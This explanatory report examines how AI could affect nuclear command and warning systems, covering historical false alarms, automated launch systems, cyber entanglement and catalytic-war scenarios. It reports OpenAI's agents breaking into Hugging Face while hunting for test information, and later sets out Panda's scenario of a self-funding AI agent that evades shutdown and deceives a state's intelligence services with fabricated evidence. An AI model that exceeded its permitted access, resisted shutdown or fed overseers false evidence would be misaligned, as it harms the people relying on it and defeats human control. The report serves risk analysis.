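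New equipment can use stronger encryption, and engineers can still get parts for it, but it often connects more systems to each other. The AEHF satellites, for example, carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces, according to the Congressional Research Service. An intruder targeting only conventional forces could therefore end up inside a system that also carries nuclear orders. The Space Force requested $1 billion for the 2025 budget year to develop the satellites' successors.

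### Russia, China and the smaller arsenals

Almost everything above concerns the United States, because it has published far more than any other nuclear state. Wehsener and colleagues call the US NC3 system the best understood in the world, though probably also the most complicated.

Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff are each said to have a briefcase for nuclear orders, but outsiders aren't certain whose agreement a launch requires. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. China long stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which protects against an unauthorised launch better than any code. US officials believe it now keeps part of its force at higher readiness.

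British submarine crews can reportedly fire their nuclear missiles without a code from outside the submarine. The safeguards are procedures, the need for several people to cooperate, and the difficulty of reaching a submerged submarine through any network.

Newer nuclear states may lack the reliable staff and robust equipment needed for both kinds of control. Wehsener and colleagues cite an argument that such states tend to sacrifice one for the other. A state that fears losing its leaders may arrange for its weapons to fire if something goes wrong. Under a law North Korea passed in 2022, an attack on its nuclear command system would lead to an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike. Nobody outside the country knows whether a machine or officers under orders would launch the strike. In either case, an intruder might be able to trigger it without a launch code by making the command system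 appear to be under attack.

### Where AI is entering nuclear command

Experts disagree about how much AI is already in NC3, partly because they define it differently. Wehsener and colleagues, who count older automation that follows fixed rules as AI, wrote in 2023 that the United States and other countries had built various AI techniques into these systems since the Cold War. Shanahan saw no evidence of plans to put AI directly into NC3, but he was referring to modern AI and to formal decisions about nuclear weapons.

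In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp wrote that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in using AI for intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. However, they reported continuing progress in some areas, such as using AI to defend NC3 networks against cyberattack.

Network defence is a sensible first use of AI, because AI can help find flaws before an attacker does. But the defensive software is itself a new target, since it needs access to much of the network and may have permission to disconnect machines that look infected. An attacker who made a healthy command post look infected might get the software to disconnect it. This would help block a launch, but it wouldn't give the attacker the codes needed to cause one.

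In early warning, AI could pick out missile launches in large amounts of sensor data. In planning, it could help match weapons to targets or adapt a strike option during a crisis. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making but keep AI subordinate to human authority. Neither use gives AI the power to launch anything, but both can affect what the president sees and which options the president hears about.

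Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter the systems around NC3, such as conventional weapons and intelligence networks. Conventional forces already use it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude during Operation Epic Fury through Maven, a military software platform made by Palantir. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, since leaders might otherwise not know that it had shaped their information.

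### How automation would lower the barrier

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once switched on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

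To misuse Perimeter, a hacker would have had to fake the sensor readings and cut the link to the leaders while the system was on, and the official in the bunker might still have refused to launch. A fully automatic system would launch in response to sensor readings, without a human order. An attacker could trigger it by faking those readings, and would not have to steal a code or deceive a crew. If the system used machine learning instead of fixed rules, its owners might not know exactly which data would trigger it.

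In 2019 the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI, because hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones could leave leaders too little time to respond before an attack destroyed the country's nuclear command, control and communications. Critics usually reply that submarines at sea would survive such an attack, so the president doesn't have to respond within minutes. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) recommends strengthening such survivable forces instead, because this removes the main defensive reason to automate.

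A state might also automate its launch system to frighten other states. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but a computer has no survival instinct. Schwartz and Horowitz compare automating the launch to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read a story set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. The warning at first didn't mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read an explicit threat to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country. In one form, President Putin would decide whether to fire. In the other, an AI system would fire automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. The two groups of citizens each saw one form, while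 the members of parliament saw both in random order.

| Effect of the automated threat, compared with the human one | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 members of parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seemed more likely to carry it out | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (0.56 points) |
| Participants were less willing to defy it | Yes; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% | No statistically significant difference | Yes; support for defiance was about 9 points lower |
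| Accidental nuclear use seemed more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (1.61 points) |

The first survey told participants that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the difference between the threats. The second survey and the survey of politicians used the same milder wording.

The politicians' answers are the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. The politicians were less willing to defy the automated threat, although they didn't think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they felt less certain about a machine they couldn't bargain with, or that they would have found it easier to explain to voters why they backed down. The effect was also modest, at 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale of support for defiance.

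In the story participants read, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real state would struggle to prove this, because it would not show its enemies the software. A state could therefore try to get the benefit of automation by bluffing. The experiments are some evidence that leaders might be tempted to claim they had automated their weapons, and weaker evidence that they would automate them.

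Leaders would also have to give up control, which is a strong reason to refuse. AI Frontiers argues that voters in a democracy would not tolerate such a proposal, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over important decisions. This argument is persuasive in ordinary times, but less so for a leader who expects to be killed in the first minutes of a war, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

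### Torges's single point of failure

Automation could create a similar weakness in forces with no nuclear weapons. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, October 2026), published by the research group Forethought, begins with how armies carry out orders. A general's order to take an island becomes thousands of smaller orders as it passes down the ranks. Soldiers normally obey, but they can question an order that makes no sense, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is plainly illegal. They may therefore block or weaken a corrupt or forged order.

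AI systems that obey perfectly would remove the protection that human hesitation provides. Torges points to plans for one piloted aircraft to direct several drones, which would replace pilots who might have hesitated. If machines also replaced the officers who coordinate the drones, and then those officers' superiors, a single person might eventually command the whole force. Anyone who captured that position would control everything below it. Torges names three candidates: a foreign hacker, an insider planning a coup, and an AI system with its own aims.

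He would borrow three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. The first, which he calls integrity of command, uses coded authentication and hardened systems to ensure the force acts only on genuine orders. The second, containment, limits how much of the force any one commander or computer can reach, and avoids any flaw shared by all parts of the force. The third, soundness of command, checks the order itself by requiring more than one party to approve it or letting subordinates refuse it on narrow grounds such as illegality.

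Containment works best when the parts of a force differ. If ten computers each control a tenth of a drone force, an attacker has more chances to capture some of it but is much less likely to capture all of it. Most of this protection disappears if all ten run the same AI model, because a single flaw could expose them all, as it could with ten identical substations.

Torges expects governments to adopt integrity and containment willingly, because these protect the commander's own control, but to resist soundness, because it limits what the commander can do. The American nuclear system fits this pattern. Its codes are elaborate, but the president can order a launch without anyone's agreement, and crews who refuse may not be able to stop it. An army that copied this system would be well protected against forged orders but would have little protection against a bad order from its own commander.

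However, he starts from the overly optimistic premise that no single mistake, hack or illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's militaries. This is hard to reconcile with one person's power to start a nuclear war. His argument is also about forces that don't yet exist, so it is useful as advice to the people who will design them, but not as evidence that anyone could seize an army today.

### Promises to keep humans in control

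In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. The statement isn't binding, and it covers only the decision itself, so a state could follow it and still let AI judge whether an attack was under way.

In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover warning and intelligence, but the paper doesn't mention AI. Shanahan notes that a draft of the US declaration on military AI contained almost the same words, but the final version leaves out nuclear weapons. The Trump administration hasn't withdrawn that declaration, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and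 the Bomb*.

In section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 budget year, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision. This addresses the danger of a forged order more directly than the leaders' statement does, but it carries no penalty and leaves the military to judge what would compromise a safeguard.

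In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a general resolution on military AI, with only Russia and North Korea voting against it. A year later, more than 110 states supported a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which called for continued human control. The United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, both voted against it. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, including those that vote for them.

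Russia is also missing from Schwartz and Horowitz's list of countries with a policy of limiting AI in NC3 (China, France, Britain and the United States). They propose a binding agreement among more of the nuclear states, with each state also writing it into its own law. They admit that checking compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they would have to read a state's most secret software to learn whether a human still had to approve a launch.

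## False warnings and misread cyberattacks

A rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch doesn't prevent a launch based on a false warning. Attackers who can't get the launch codes could still cause a nuclear war by convincing a president that missiles are on their way, leading the president to order a launch.

An intrusion into a warning or command network could make the system show an attack that isn't happening, or hide what the sensors are detecting. Operators could also discover an intruder who had come for another purpose, such as spying, and mistake the intrusion for the first step of a nuclear strike.

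### How officers check a warning

Two US senators investigated the American warning system after a run of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, checks each warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, but other heat sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. Radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. The reasoning behind this approach, called dual phenomenology, is that the two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so something that fools one should not fool the other.

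Officers discuss a warning in up to three conferences. Duty officers at four command posts first hold a missile display conference to examine the data. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference adds the president. In 1979, duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and the first half of 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, and as of 1980 nobody had convened a missile attack conference.

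On 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at four in the morning. He later told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

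### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, although satellites and radars had detected none. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live displays, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The test data stayed on the live system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

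A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines.

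Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for the cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the test message so that it no longer looked like a warning, and added a display of its outgoing messages, which it had previously been unable to see.

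During one of these alarms, Odom telephoned Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called back and said 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates them to June 1980. The June date fits the figure of 2,200 better, because the faulty chip behind the June alarms put twos in the missile counts.

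On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported first one American missile and then four more. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he couldn't be certain. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the radars had not confirmed the launches.

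The timing made the alarm more dangerous. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior officials feared a Western first strike that autumn under cover of a NATO exercise. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits Petrov alone with stopping a Soviet launch. That probably overstates his role, because he had no authority to launch and his superiors could still have waited for radar confirmation. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, judge the alarm roughly equivalent to an American threat assessment conference that did not escalate further.

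On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a rocket rising from Norway that resembled a Trident missile from an American submarine. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar crews. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and he consulted his military chiefs until it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which a false warning led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response. The radars had worked correctly, so better sensors would not have prevented the alarm.

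### The chance of two alarms at once

A simple calculation shows how much protection a second kind of sensor provides. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radars each give two serious false alarms a year, that each alarm lasts ten minutes, and that the two systems fail independently. A radar alarm overlaps a satellite alarm if it starts less than ten minutes before or after it, which is a window of 20 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps per year is

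2 × 2 × 20 / 525,600 ≈ 0.00015

or about one in 6,600 years.

The figure of 6,600 years depends almost entirely on satellite and radar false alarms being independent. If one satellite alarm in a hundred had a cause that also set off the radars, both systems would give a false warning together about once in 50 years. An attacker able to trigger both together would be such a cause. The 6,600-year figure would then no longer apply, because the rate of joint false warnings would depend on how often the attacker tried and succeeded.

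Triggering false warnings from both satellites and radar would be very hard, because the attacker would have to fake a satellite detection and then, minutes later, radar tracks with matching numbers, positions and speeds. In 1980 the satellites and one of the radar systems that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four command posts, which also received NORAD's analysis. A false picture at NORAD alone would have conflicted with the direct displays, as it did that June. A memo from that month, published by the National Security Archive, describes a secure telephone line between the command centres that let staff overrule false computer reports. The present layout is largely secret, and nobody has publicly shown that an intruder could defeat it.

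AI agents would have one advantage in creating a false warning, because a group could work on several intrusions in parallel and produce consistent false data. Warning systems already contain some realistic false data, which the military needs for tests and training. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) reports that in March 1980 a simulated target was confused with a real one during tests at a radar site that was not yet in service.

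Defenders may also make their own sensors less independent of one another. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. She adds that AI could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect a broken sensor. Such tools might have identified some of the false alarms above sooner. But if one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw could produce the same mistake in both.

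### Why a crisis weakens the check

During the Cold War, NORAD could reach high confidence in an attack even if only one kind of sensor detected it. Barrett and colleagues cite an account by Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and needed only two of the three to indicate an attack. In a severe crisis, the intelligence might already point to an attack, so a warning from either satellites or radars could be enough.

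With the illustrative numbers above, a three-week crisis has about a 21% chance of containing at least one serious false alarm from the satellite or radar system. The chance that a satellite alarm and a radar alarm overlap during those weeks is about one in 110,000.

An intruder could also contribute to a false warning by disabling a sensor. Blair wrote that NORAD worried that saboteurs might cause an unexplained outage, and that in a nuclear crisis it would treat the loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action as a positive sign of attack. Disabling a sensor is much easier than faking consistent data about a missile, for the same reason that blocking a launch order is easier than forging one.

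These rules may have changed since Blair described them. They made some sense at the time, because an enemy planning a first strike would want to blind the warning system beforehand, and a state that ignored every outage would be easier to surprise.

False data could also hide a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" in the command posts after officers recognised the June 1980 error. They asked whether those officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a stream of obviously false data.

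### Acton's entanglement argument

An intruder can cause alarm without touching any warning data. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, explains how this could happen during a conventional war between nuclear states. Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or of the systems that support them. The Carnegie Endowment, where Acton works, includes missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, but his argument concerns shared command and warning systems. It has five steps:

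1. A nuclear state uses some of the same satellites, radars and networks for conventional war and for nuclear warning or command.
2. Its enemy therefore has a good reason to attack them in a conventional war.
3. The attack also weakens the state's nuclear command, whatever the enemy intended.
4. The state can see the damage but not the intention, and it may assume the worst.
5. It prepares to use nuclear weapons, or uses them.

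American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for nuclear missiles, but they also detect conventional ones and can help missile defences intercept them. An enemy that wanted its conventional missiles to get through would have a reason to blind the satellites, and the United States would then lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack. The shared AEHF communication satellites present the same problem.

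Acton describes three ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war. The state may feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them, which strategists call crisis instability. It may mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Or it may fear that it will soon be unable to limit the damage from a nuclear war, for example by destroying enemy missiles before they launch, and decide to act while it still can. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window".

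The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to attacks on its nuclear forces or their command or warning systems. Barrett and colleagues cite a similar account of Russian doctrine, in which an attack on key parts of the warning or command system during a crisis could lead Russia to consider a first strike.

One danger Acton discusses is that a state could mistake espionage for sabotage. A spy and a saboteur both need to enter the network, obtain administrator privileges, map the connected machines and leave a way to return. They differ only in what they do with this access, and a spy can become a saboteur by sending one new command. An operator who finds malicious software in a satellite ground station may be able to see what it has copied but can't know what its owner plans to do next. If the station serves both nuclear and conventional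 forces, the operator also may not know which the intruder was interested in. Disconnecting the infected machines to clean them could also leave the state with less warning of an attack at a dangerous moment.

Critics answer that states have attacked such systems without causing a nuclear war. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* makes this point about weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. It suggests there may even be "deterrence through entanglement", in which leaders avoid a target because attacking it would be too risky. In a more direct example, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

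Hackers have also spied on nuclear organisations without causing a nuclear alert. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence entered the business networks of the agency that maintains American warheads. The United States responded with sanctions.

These cases are evidence against the idea that any intrusion or strike near a nuclear system is likely to cause a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence about what would happen in a war between two large nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to mistake the attack for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike, and the 2020 intrusion happened in peacetime. Acton's argument is plausible and partly supported by official statements, but nobody has seen the whole sequence happen.

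### What fast and numerous AI intruders would change

AI agents could increase the number of intrusions that officers might misread. Suppose that each intrusion into a dual-use network independently has a one in a thousand chance of causing a serious nuclear alarm. With ten intrusions a year, there would be a 1% chance of at least one such alarm, and with a thousand, a 63% chance. The real increase would probably be smaller, because officers who saw intrusions every week would get used to them, but they could then also dismiss a serious one.

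The speed and breadth of an intrusion may matter more than the number of agents involved. A human team usually works through one network at a time, and defenders may take weeks or months to detect the team. A large group of agents could enter a satellite ground station, a communications contractor and a military office network on the same day. Defenders who discovered all three intrusions at once might reasonably suspect a coordinated attack, even if the agents had only used stolen passwords to move from one network to the next.

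Agents could also enter a nuclear network that nobody chose as a target. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they were looking for information about a test, and a state's cyber agents might similarly stray from a conventional network into a nuclear one. "Deterrence through entanglement" might not prevent this, because it works only on an attacker who knows what the system does and fears the consequences.

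The state that started the agents might then be unable to explain what happened. OpenAI took nine days to connect the break-in at Hugging Face to its own agents, whereas NORAD's uncertainty in November 1979 lasted eight minutes. A government that denied responsibility over a hotline might be wrong, and its rival might not believe it even if it was right. A third party that wanted the two states to fight could exploit this uncertainty.

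Automated defence could increase the danger of misreading a cyberattack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 60 specialists at which one panellist argued that slow decisions can help to prevent escalation because they leave time for diplomacy. If AI software detected an intrusion, attributed it to a foreign state and recommended a response within seconds, officials might lose the hours in which they would normally find an innocent explanation. However, the same software could help if it quickly established that the intruder had only copied office email.

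No public evidence shows AI agents inside a nuclear warning or command network.

### A model of war by mistake

Barrett and colleagues estimated how often false warnings might cause a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure. For a war to start this way, a false alarm must occur, officers must take it seriously enough to consult the leader, and the leader must order a launch. The model treats calm periods and crises separately, and adds a small contribution from nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other state.

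The model uses American figures from 1977 to 1983 for the number of alarms. Each year had between 43 and 255 display conferences about possible threats, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. In the model, the most likely rate of crises is one every 50 years, and each crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.

In a crisis, an alarm that officers can't resolve in time also counts as a serious warning. If alarms take y minutes to resolve on average and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is

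e^(−w/y)

In their appendix, Barrett and colleagues treat 16 minutes as Russia's typical decision time in a crisis when the warning concerns intercontinental missiles. An alarm that takes 3.5 minutes to resolve on average has a 1% chance of lasting longer than that. With one minute to decide, the chance is 75%. If a submarine fires from close by, there may be almost no time to decide.

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The table gives the annual probability of a launch caused by a false warning.

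| | Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | Leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Range that contains 90% of the results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both states keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both states lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The probability that a leader would launch is the weakest input. For calm periods, the only relevant case was 1995, when Yeltsin did not launch. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for this case, which gave an average of one in three. For crises, they had no cases and used an average of one in two. If leaders would almost always wait, the results are far too high.

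The model treats every serious alarm that officers dismiss as evidence that they will dismiss the next. With fewer false alarms, there is less of this evidence, so the model assigns each alarm a higher chance of reaching the leader. This side effect of the method partly cancels the benefit of having fewer alarms.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They assumed that Russian systems and procedures were similar to American ones. NORAD had published no alarm rates since the mid-1980s, and crises may be rarer than during the Cold War. On the other hand, the model leaves out many ways the system could fail. They also compared their results with the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no such war happened. That record is grounds for rejecting a best estimate above about 8% a year, but not for choosing between 2% and 0.002%.

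The model is more useful for comparing dangers than for its headline figure. With the most likely values, crises take up about 0.1% of the time but account for roughly half of the estimated risk. A day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day. The model doesn't include cyberattacks, and it assumes that false alarms come at random times. An intruder who waited for a crisis would break that assumption. A state's own agents might too, because states have more reason to send them into each other's networks when war seems close.

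### What the record of false alarms can prove

Officers or leaders caught every publicly known false alarm before it led to a launch. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the data to be false. Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step, although he expected more false alarms.

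The record is too short to justify that much confidence. If each of the four alarms above was an independent test of the safeguards, four successes in four tests are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Adding the two other American alarms of 1979 and 1980 that led to threat assessment conferences lowers this limit to 39%. The true rate is probably far lower, but the reason to think so is that several further checks stood between most of these alarms and a launch.

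The public record may also be incomplete. Historians learned of another false alarm, on 28 May 1980, from a memo that became public decades later, and details of the alarm remain classified.

In June 1980, several command posts independently reached the same conclusion, but in 1983 the outcome depended heavily on Petrov's judgment. He later said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he thought a colleague might have reported a real attack.

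Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes when the deeper problem was the design of the warning system. He pointed out that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. American precautions might also have alarmed the Soviet Union. In 1980 reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers who saw American forces go on alert might put their own forces on alert and start a chain reaction. One official would say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

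Accidents may also be easier to recognise than deliberate deception. The chip produced random numbers, and the Soviet satellite reported an implausibly small attack. A skilled attacker would try to avoid both mistakes. The November 1979 alarm is the closest thing to a test of this, because it came from software written to imitate a large Soviet attack. NORAD still rejected it within eight minutes, but it could do so because its satellites and radars were working and nobody had tampered with their data.

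## An AI system that provokes war between two states

An attacker could start a nuclear war by giving two hostile states a reason to fight, without tampering with a warning system. This is called catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst, which sets off a reaction and is left unchanged by it.

### What the third party stood to gain

During the Cold War, the usual worry was that a small or new nuclear power might set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, the American strategist Herman Kahn (1962) imagined submarine-launched missiles destroying two of a nation's cities, with the victim unable to tell which of several navies had fired them. An obvious suspect would make matters worse, because a third country could attack more safely if it knew whom the victim would blame. Kahn thought that private groups with suitcase bombs might do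 something similar.

He wrote only that such attackers would have "purposes of their own", but several are easy to imagine. A weak state might hope that two stronger rivals would ruin each other. An ally might want to draw its protector into a local conflict, and a crisis would be enough for that. In the 1980s, for example, South Africa's apartheid government planned to reveal its secret nuclear bombs if it faced defeat, so that the United States would step in. Kahn also described the reverse case, in which a great power fakes a missile launch by a small nuclear state as an excuse to disarm it.

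No catalytic nuclear war ever happened, and Johnson (2021) notes in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that many people considered the idea unworkable. An obvious drawback of Kahn's version was that the third party needed its own nuclear weapons.

### Johnson's instigators

James Johnson, the strategist whose terms for escalation appeared earlier, argues that this requirement has gone. A third party can now work on the information that leaders rely on, with AI as its tool. The instigators are still people: terrorists, hackers or a hostile government. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson's summary of his article, gives three scenarios:

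- A group attacks the computers of two rival states at once, and each state blames the other.
- A group floods social media with fake satellite images of one state's mobile missile launchers on the move, and the rival strikes first.
- A state hires hackers to slip a deepfake (a realistic AI-made video of something that never happened) into a second state's intelligence systems. It shows a third state's generals plotting an attack.

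In all three scenarios, a false belief leads very quickly to a military strike. Johnson attributes this to psychology. Leaders under stress rely on fast, intuitive judgment and tend to see what they expect, and people often accept a fake that fits their beliefs even when it is easy to debunk. But he allows that software might expose the fake, or that the accused state might reassure its rival through diplomats.

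His best real example is from 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had them too, and Israel's defence ministry then dismissed the story as fiction. The crude fake had fooled a senior minister of a nuclear state in peacetime, but it led to nothing worse than a tweet.

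### Panda's third party

*Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Ankit Panda, 2026) takes the older scenario in which an instigator C provokes war between states A and B, and makes C an AI agent or a group of them. Panda had been following that summer's AI incidents and believed he might be the first to publish the idea. The agent he describes pays for its own computing. It never needs to interact with a nuclear system, so the argument holds even if every launch code and warning sensor is secure.

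A developer can switch off an agent that runs on the developer's machines, but a self-funding agent that rents its own computers is much harder to find and stop. It is also hard to deter because it has no cities to lose, whereas a small state that tricked two great powers into war would have to fear their revenge if they found out.

Panda takes the term "self-sovereign" from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, who describe four levels of independence. At level 1, a person supplies the agent's accounts and computing, and can end it by withdrawing them. At level 2, the agent controls its own funds and covers its costs:

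expected revenue ≥ cost of model use + tools + computers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

It still depends on one host, which can shut it down. At level 3 it copies itself to new machines faster than anyone removes the copies. A level 4 agent can also rewrite its own methods and code when conditions change.

### How close present systems are

AI agents on Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024, already hold their own digital wallets, issue cryptocurrency tokens to raise money and produce successor agents, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026). Some survived under market pressure and others died out. Secure hardware can let an agent generate the keys to its wallet and seal them so that even the person who started the agent can't access them.

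Qu and colleagues are less impressed by these agents' finances. Most of the agents depend on a single source of income, typically joke cryptocurrencies, and one change in a platform's rules can leave them unable to operate. Honest work also pays badly. On a test built from real freelance projects, one of the best agents of 2025 completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard, though models have improved a great deal since and that figure is probably out of date. Another agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week from blog posts. Qu and colleagues cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, so running it continuously for that week would cost $168 and leave $32 for other expenses.

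They conclude that self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility, although they concede that no full example exists. They answer most objections by saying that an obstacle will make such agents rarer without ruling them out. That is a fair reply to the claim that such agents are impossible, but the agent in Panda's scenarios must also be rich, patient and well hidden. An agent that calls a company's model also depends on that company, unless it switches to an open-weight model run on rented machines.

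### The analyst who was never wrong

In Panda's most detailed scenario, which involves no hacking, an agent poses online as a human analyst who studies state B's missiles from public sources. Journalists cite the account, and state A's intelligence services quietly follow it. During a crisis, the agent publishes fabricated but consistent evidence that B has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base. A's analysts believe the evidence because the account's earlier posts have always been accurate. They conclude that A would have less warning of an attack, and A raises its alert level.

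Panda stops there. The last two rows of this table carry the story on to a war.

| Step | What must be true | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent builds a reputation | It pays its way for months or years, and nobody insists on meeting the analyst | The platform bans the account, or a journalist checks who is behind it |
| Its reports prove right | It can get satellite images and read them as well as the specialists do | A bad mistake, or an image seller that vets its customers |
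| A's intelligence services rely on it | They treat an anonymous account as evidence | They investigate the account, or use it only as a hint about where to look |
| It publishes the fabrication | It has some use for a crisis, its training doesn't hold it back, and the fake matches what others can see of the base | Rival analysts spot an inconsistency, or a fresh image contradicts the fake |
| A raises its alert level | A can't check the claim in time, and has no equally good AI of its own examining it | A's own satellites, intercepted messages or informants |
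| B prepares its forces in response | B notices the alert and fears an attack | A explains itself, or B waits |
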